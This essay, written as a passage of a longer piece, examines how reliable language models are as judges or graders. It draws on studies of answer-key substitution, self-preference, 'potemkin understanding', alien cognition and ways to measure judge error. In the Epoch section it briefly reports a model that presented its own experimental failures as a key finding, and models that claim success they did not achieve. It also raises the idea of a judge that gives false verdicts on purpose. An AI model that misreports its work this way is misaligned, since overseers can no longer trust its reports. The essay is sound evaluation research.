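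Knowing the answer can even make a judge worse. Companies and researchers often give a judge a reference answer and tell it to grade by that answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing the reference with a different answer. For a question whose original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new reference might be Jens Lehmann. A judge that followed its instructions would then approve "Jens Lehmann" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

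Many judges did not grade by the new reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. Half of the answers in this test matched the new reference and half matched the old one, so a judge that accepted only answers that were true and matched the new reference would reject all of them and score 50%, about the same as GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues found that the drop nearly disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer. It was largest on the science questions, which concern facts that models tend to get right.

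A judge model that refuses to approve false statements about science may be working properly, but the same tendency leads it to mark correct answers wrong when the answer key contains newer information than the model does. Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of judge models and found that larger models were not consistently better. Their results for GPT-5 don't support such a general claim, because its accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before replying lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

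### Judging their own work

A model may find its own answers the hardest to judge. Tan and colleagues made a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. The new set was difficult for Claude by design, since it included only questions that Claude had answered inconsistently. But any model that checks its own answers faces a similar difficulty, because its mistakes tend to be on the questions it finds difficult.

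A judge may also prefer its own writing, and greater ability doesn't seem to reduce this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so.

A model may prefer its own output because it has a mistaken standard for what makes a chart or a research plan good. It will then write a poor one and rate it by the same standard. In that case, weak judging and weak production have the same cause, and asking the model to check its work will not help much.

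The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of tests, a model misjudged its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had the information it needed to notice its mistake, and a person reviewing the experiment would probably have asked why so many runs were empty.

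Epoch also tested whether models could discover a new method for training AI. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had obtained. Owen and Bye (2026) subtitled their summary of the results "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

### People as graders

Oh and colleagues contrast models with human graders, who we presume can do the tasks they grade, but they didn't test this presumption. Even if it is true, it doesn't establish that people who solve problems well also grade them well, because being able to solve a problem might be necessary but not sufficient for grading it. A mathematician who sees the answer at once could still miss the error in a student's very different solution.

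Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could grade school maths rather than assuming that anyone who can do it can grade it. Candidates studied a manual, watched a demonstration and graded a trial set, and were hired on the basis of the trial. Two people then labelled each solution, and a supervisor reviewed their disagreements. Tan and colleagues are more pessimistic about people without such preparation. They argue that crowd workers who judge difficult answers in a hurry may favour whichever is longer or sounds more plausible, much as researchers say judge models do.

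A fair comparison would have the same people answer a set of questions and grade other people's answers to them, counting the mistakes they caught separately from the right answers they approved. Without that test, the human side of the contrast is an assumption. If people who answered well missed a third of the mistakes, GPT-4, which missed a fifth on the trivia questions, would compare well.

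## Whether an unfamiliar profile is a reason for distrust

A journal that needs a referee usually looks for someone who has written good papers on the subject. The editor may never have tested this person as a referee, but assumes that an author of good papers can recognise a bad one. The same assumption is riskier with language models, for the following reason:

1. In people, skill at producing good work is evidence of understanding, and so of skill at judging.
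2. In models, the link between producing and judging is weak.
3. A model's good output is therefore not good evidence that it judges well.

A stronger conclusion takes three more steps:

4. Models combine their abilities in an unfamiliar way because they have an alien cognition.
5. An alien cognition gives unreliable verdicts.
6. Models' verdicts are therefore unreliable.

The modest conclusion, in step 3, requires only that the same sign can mean different things in different creatures, not a theory of how models think. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, gives the example of a wide grin, which probably reflects happiness in a baby but terror in a monkey. The studies of judge models assumed the human half of the argument. Answering scores help to tell strong judges from weak ones, but not to choose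 between two similarly strong models. So the modest conclusion is reasonable, but good output is still some evidence of understanding.

The stronger conclusion needs much more support. Step 4 attributes the gap between producing and judging to one cause, but the number of options in a test, the wording of a prompt or the choice of training data can also create one. Step 5 depends on the assumption that whatever is unfamiliar is also unreliable. Step 6 treats the lack of a reason for trust as a reason for distrust.

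As a made-up example, suppose half of the people and half of the models being considered are good judges. Among people, 80% of the good judges and 20% of the poor ones write well, so a person who writes well has an 80% chance of being a good judge. Among models, 80% of the good judges and 70% of the poor ones write well, so a model that writes well has a 53% chance. Good writing is therefore almost no evidence that a model is a good judge, but it doesn't lower the chance below the initial 50%.

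### Expecting too much from a good answer

People seem to draw conclusions about models much as they do about human experts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed participants how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. Participants kept their original estimate for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers looked for pairs that would change people's minds. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

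Such revisions matter because people decide what to use a model for. If $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of question $x$ among the questions people give to model $f$, and $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the model's performance in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

A more capable model can score lower on this measure. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first model soon notice its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it is always right. Users of the second see it solve a hard calculus problem and assume it can solve the easier ones. If they ask all three kinds of question equally often, it is wrong a third of the time.

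Vafa and colleagues used the survey to predict which questions people would give to real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the larger models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident about them after seeing a few answers. The people surveyed didn't have to infer from a model's writing how well it would judge, but that is a bigger leap than inferring from its answer to one exam question how it would do on another.

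### Explaining without applying

The best support for the stronger view comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They first argue that an exam covering only a tiny fraction of the possible questions can show that a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways and a good exam detects all of them.

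They define an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that labels every relevant example as valid or invalid. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \implies f = f^*$$

A person who gets every question in the keystone right must understand the concept. Take the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people only ever make two mistakes about it, believing that the middle line has eight syllables or that any three-line poem is a haiku. Then it is enough to ask whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku, because anyone who says no has avoided both mistakes.

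A model might make a mistake that no person makes, such as rejecting that poem but accepting one with lines of five, seven and six syllables. It would pass the test without understanding haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. They conclude that a test made for people is valid for models when $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, where $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that models might hold. Strictly, it is enough that every misunderstanding found in models also occurs in people, even if people also make other mistakes.

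In the main example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised the mistake. They consider this combination impossible in a person. The failure was in production, not judgment, because GPT-4o, like the boy who said "fis", could identify a mistake it had just made.

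To measure how common such cases are, researchers had seven models define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Of the definitions, 94.2% were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could classify examples of the concept, generate an example that obeyed certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The table shows the percentage of responses that were wrong.

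| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 43 | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All models | 28 | 40 | 40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues report a rate of 0.55 for classifying, not 28%, because they double this score, though not the other two, so that guessing between "yes" and "no" gives 1. On their scale, all seven models did worse at classifying than at generating, but in the plain percentages above, six of the seven did worse at generating. Neither comparison is neutral, since a model can guess a yes/no answer but can hardly guess a valid haiku. The results therefore show models failing at both tasks after giving a correct definition, which is not a simple reversal of the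 human order.

The constraints also made the generation tasks harder than they sound. Gemini 2.0 classified about 82% of the game-theory examples correctly but failed every game-theory generation task. One task was to invent a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of outcomes in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Many people who understand that kind of outcome would still get the table wrong.

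Some of the classification errors may be differences of opinion. The psychology examples were posts from the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting", and the models had to say whether the writer showed a certain bias, such as overestimating how much other people notice them. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of three psychologists. Models were wrong 31% to 41% of the time on these posts, compared with 9% to 27% in game theory, where the answers are less debatable.

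### Whether people do the same

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people. They argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with examples they chose for that purpose. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise a definition without being able to use it. It also accuses the researchers of inflating their numbers by doubling them, but its corrected table halves all three columns, although the researchers had doubled only one.

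The objection about students is serious. If people can define a concept without understanding it, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either, and a model that fails after defining the concept may be making a human mistake. Mitchell mentions that many young children learn to count before they understand what the numbers mean. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone, which added correctly classified examples to the definition, and found only a modest improvement. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, which a model with 90% accuracy would do only 35% of the time.

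Mitchell's group asked people and models to work out how one coloured grid turned into another and to state the rule. When they produced the right grid, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. The models had received the colours as arbitrary numbers, which people never saw, and some of the models' unintended rules relied on those numbers. The comparison suggests that right answers are weaker evidence of understanding in models than in people, but the difference is one of degree.

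*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) found a similar problem in newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with invented laws of physics, and none of their 15 attempts met all the criteria. Typically a model correctly stated that a quantity decays exponentially with time, then calculated the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. People also fall back on habit. A British visitor to France can explain that cars drive on the right and still look the wrong way before crossing.

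### Contradicting themselves

Another experiment in *Potemkin Understanding* tested judging more directly. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of the same concepts, then said in a separate conversation whether each one was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so 2% of the time or less. If self-contradiction is a sign of alien cognition, the reasoning models showed far less of it. But a model that writes a bad example and then approves it counts as consistent, so a low rate of self-contradiction doesn't show that its judgments are right.

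Mancoridis and colleagues also had each model write new questions related to ones it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade its answers. In case the model simply approved everything, they also had it grade deliberately spoiled versions. The grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, because either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and the method misses cases where the model approves its own mistake. But it is a lower bound on mistakes of any kind, including slips in arithmetic and failed attempts to spoil an answer. People who graded their own work would make some of these mistakes too.

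*Potemkin Understanding* gives a good reason to doubt that tests made for people are valid for models, which supports the modest conclusion. It doesn't establish the stronger one, because it doesn't show that people don't make such mistakes. Even if they don't, our evidence that the models judged 28% of the examples wrongly is the researchers' count of the errors, not the strangeness of those errors.

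### What "alien" means

The stronger argument is appealing partly because the word "alien" has several meanings. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist at OpenAI, emphasises where models come from. He argues that because a fundamentally different process produces machine intelligence, we can't assume that it follows human principles or extends them to new situations as people would. He is writing about values, but the point also applies to grading. A different origin removes a reason to expect human-like behaviour, but it doesn't make a system unreliable, since we can trust thermometers even though they also have a different origin from ours.

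Pachocki also describes a different mix of abilities, with machines ahead of people in some respects and behind in others. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an extreme example, using 17 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting the regions in a drawing. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it is excellent at reasoning and coding. Their low scores, rather than their odd mix of abilities, are the reason not to use these models to check such puzzles. A model with an equally odd mix could be an excellent judge of computer code.

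*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people in 258 psychology experiments, on questions such as who deserves the blame for an accident. In the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. One half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half, after a statistical correction for the smaller groups. Larger models answered more like people, but progress was much slower than in mathematics or coding.

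Whether this matters for a judge depends on its job. Many of these questions have no correct answer, so a model that assigns blame differently isn't necessarily wrong. But if a company wants to know which of two replies its customers would prefer, human opinion is the standard, and a judge that doesn't share it will give wrong verdicts. In the 11 experiments for which the original papers reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

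Models also share some human weaknesses. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested people and DeepSeek-R1 on 160 problems that involve finding the best explanation for something. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems the model solved, but only 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on those it got wrong.

This similarity may not help someone who wants a model to judge answers. Suppose a person and a model each miss 20% of the mistakes in a set of answers. If their misses are independent, only 4% of the mistakes will get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% still will, and adding the model doesn't help. A judge with unfamiliar weaknesses can therefore be more useful than one that shares ours, provided that it isn't much worse overall.

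Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider the more radical possibility that models use concepts people lack. They define $M$ as all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ as those that people can adequately interpret. They are interested in the remainder, $X = M \setminus H$.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that there is room for such concepts because finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list. If a model's internal state can vary continuously, the possible ways of dividing its states into two groups can't be listed this way, so there must be distinctions that no description picks out. Real models have finitely many states, but even 100 states can be divided in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$. The argument proves very little about models in particular, since it applies equally to a thermometer with a continuous scale.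 Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these distinctions are arbitrary, and that it is an open empirical question whether trained models use any that are beyond our understanding.

Even if they do, Pierucci and colleagues emphasise that researchers could still locate such a concept, measure when it is active and test what happens when they alter it. Researchers can test a judge's verdicts in a similar way. A sniffer dog distinguishes smells that people have no names for, and its handlers trust it because they have tested it.

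Pierucci and colleagues mention two other meanings. A model might have ideas that people can understand but were unlikely to reach themselves, which is no problem if the model can explain its judgments. Or it might have alien goals, which would be a reason for distrust because it might give false verdicts on purpose. But a difference between how well a model writes and how well it judges isn't evidence of hidden goals.

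### The human profile as the standard

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers who are careful not to treat models as human can make the opposite mistake of holding them to human standards without justification. They describe two forms of this bias. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of it, even if something unrelated caused the failure. The other, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a successful model has an ability because it works differently from a person.

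Their example of chauvinism concerns addition. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums couldn't add, because it would fail on any sum outside the table. But a model with a general method for addition can add, even if no person uses that method. A method should be judged by whether it works on new cases, but in step 5 of the stronger argument, its unfamiliarity alone counts against it.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the test. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. In other cases, a model fails because it has to answer after too few internal steps of calculation. In a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for their jars, one experimental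 model filled the blank with "jars", but changed its answer to "glow sticks" when it was allowed more steps.

People are the only undisputed example of a creature that thinks with language, so one might object that there is no other standard to use. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that resembling us shouldn't be a condition for having an ability. This seems right, and it undermines the stronger conclusion but not the modest one. An editor who assumes that a model can referee papers because it writes good ones is also treating it as human, though in the model's favor. The charge of bias also doesn't excuse the mistakes a model has made as a judge. Children and some adults with brain damage can also say things they don't fully understand, but that doesn't qualify them as examiners.

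### Testing the judge instead

The most practical reply to the stronger argument is that we can measure a judge's reliability without knowing how it works. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used models to grade scientific answers. To check the grades, five experts independently relabelled a sample without seeing the judge's verdict or which model had written the answer. The judges agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This standard isn't very demanding if experts often disagree, but a human replacement would have to meet the same one.

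A judge can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, as long as we know how many. Suppose it approves a share $a$ of the right answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. If it approves a share $q$ of all the answers, the share that is really right is

$$p = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

If a judge approves 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 72% of all answers, then 70% of the answers are right. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a method that builds these error rates into the estimate and also lets them differ between kinds of answer. Such corrections work for averages, but they don't show which of the approved answers are wrong.

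Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of this reply. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source, whether or not it understands anything. They worry about what happens when the questions change.

### When nobody can check

Measuring a judge model's error rates requires knowing the right verdicts. People most want a judge model when they don't know those verdicts, either because checking takes too long or because the question is too hard.

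The cost of expert evaluation is a considerable obstacle by itself. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared models with experts on decisions typical of European executives, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. But a different group of experts would produce somewhat different scores, and each new model requires the experts' time again. Researchers may be tempted to let a model supply the missing labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 collections of computer code, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The accuracy reported for the model being tested as a judge was therefore mostly its agreement with another model. Both models came from the same family, so errors they shared could have been counted as correct judgments.

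More money doesn't help when the question is too hard for people. Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof. An investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later discovered that Hans could answer only if he could see the questioner's face and the questioner knew the answer. He had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed. Ordinary tests had made him look reliable, but he would have been useless for any sum that people couldn't do themselves.

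A judge model could have a similar weakness. If it favours answers that sound careful and confident, it will do well where good answers also sound better than bad ones, but it will miss convincing mistakes, which are also the most likely to deceive a human checker. Suppose the judge in the calculation above approves 50% of wrong answers to hard questions instead of 30%. If it again approves 72% of the answers, the formula with the old error rates still gives an estimate of 70% correct, but the true figure is 55%.

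If we use a judge on questions where people haven't tested it, we have to assume something about how its skill carries over. With human experts, we know from long experience that someone who can mark calculus can nearly always mark arithmetic. We have much less experience with models, and what we have isn't reassuring. Wu and colleagues found that the same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic, sometimes when both experiments came from the same paper. They measured similarity to people rather than accuracy, but it would be surprising if accuracy were always much easier to predict.

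An unfamiliar profile is thus a reason for caution about untested verdicts, though not a reason to think them wrong. Caution is also warranted because, according to Pachocki, current training methods generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. A judge may therefore do better on questions with known answers than on the rest. He also notes that when developers train models to behave well, another AI usually evaluates the behaviour. He considers this effective in the average case but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training has covered.

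Researchers can still test a judge on forecasts whose outcomes will later be known, or on long proofs that a computer can verify. They can also plant mistakes in difficult work and count how many the judge finds. If it finds all of 100 planted mistakes, its true rate of missing mistakes of that kind is probably below 3%. But the planted mistakes may not resemble the real ones, because researchers can only plant mistakes they already know how to recognise.
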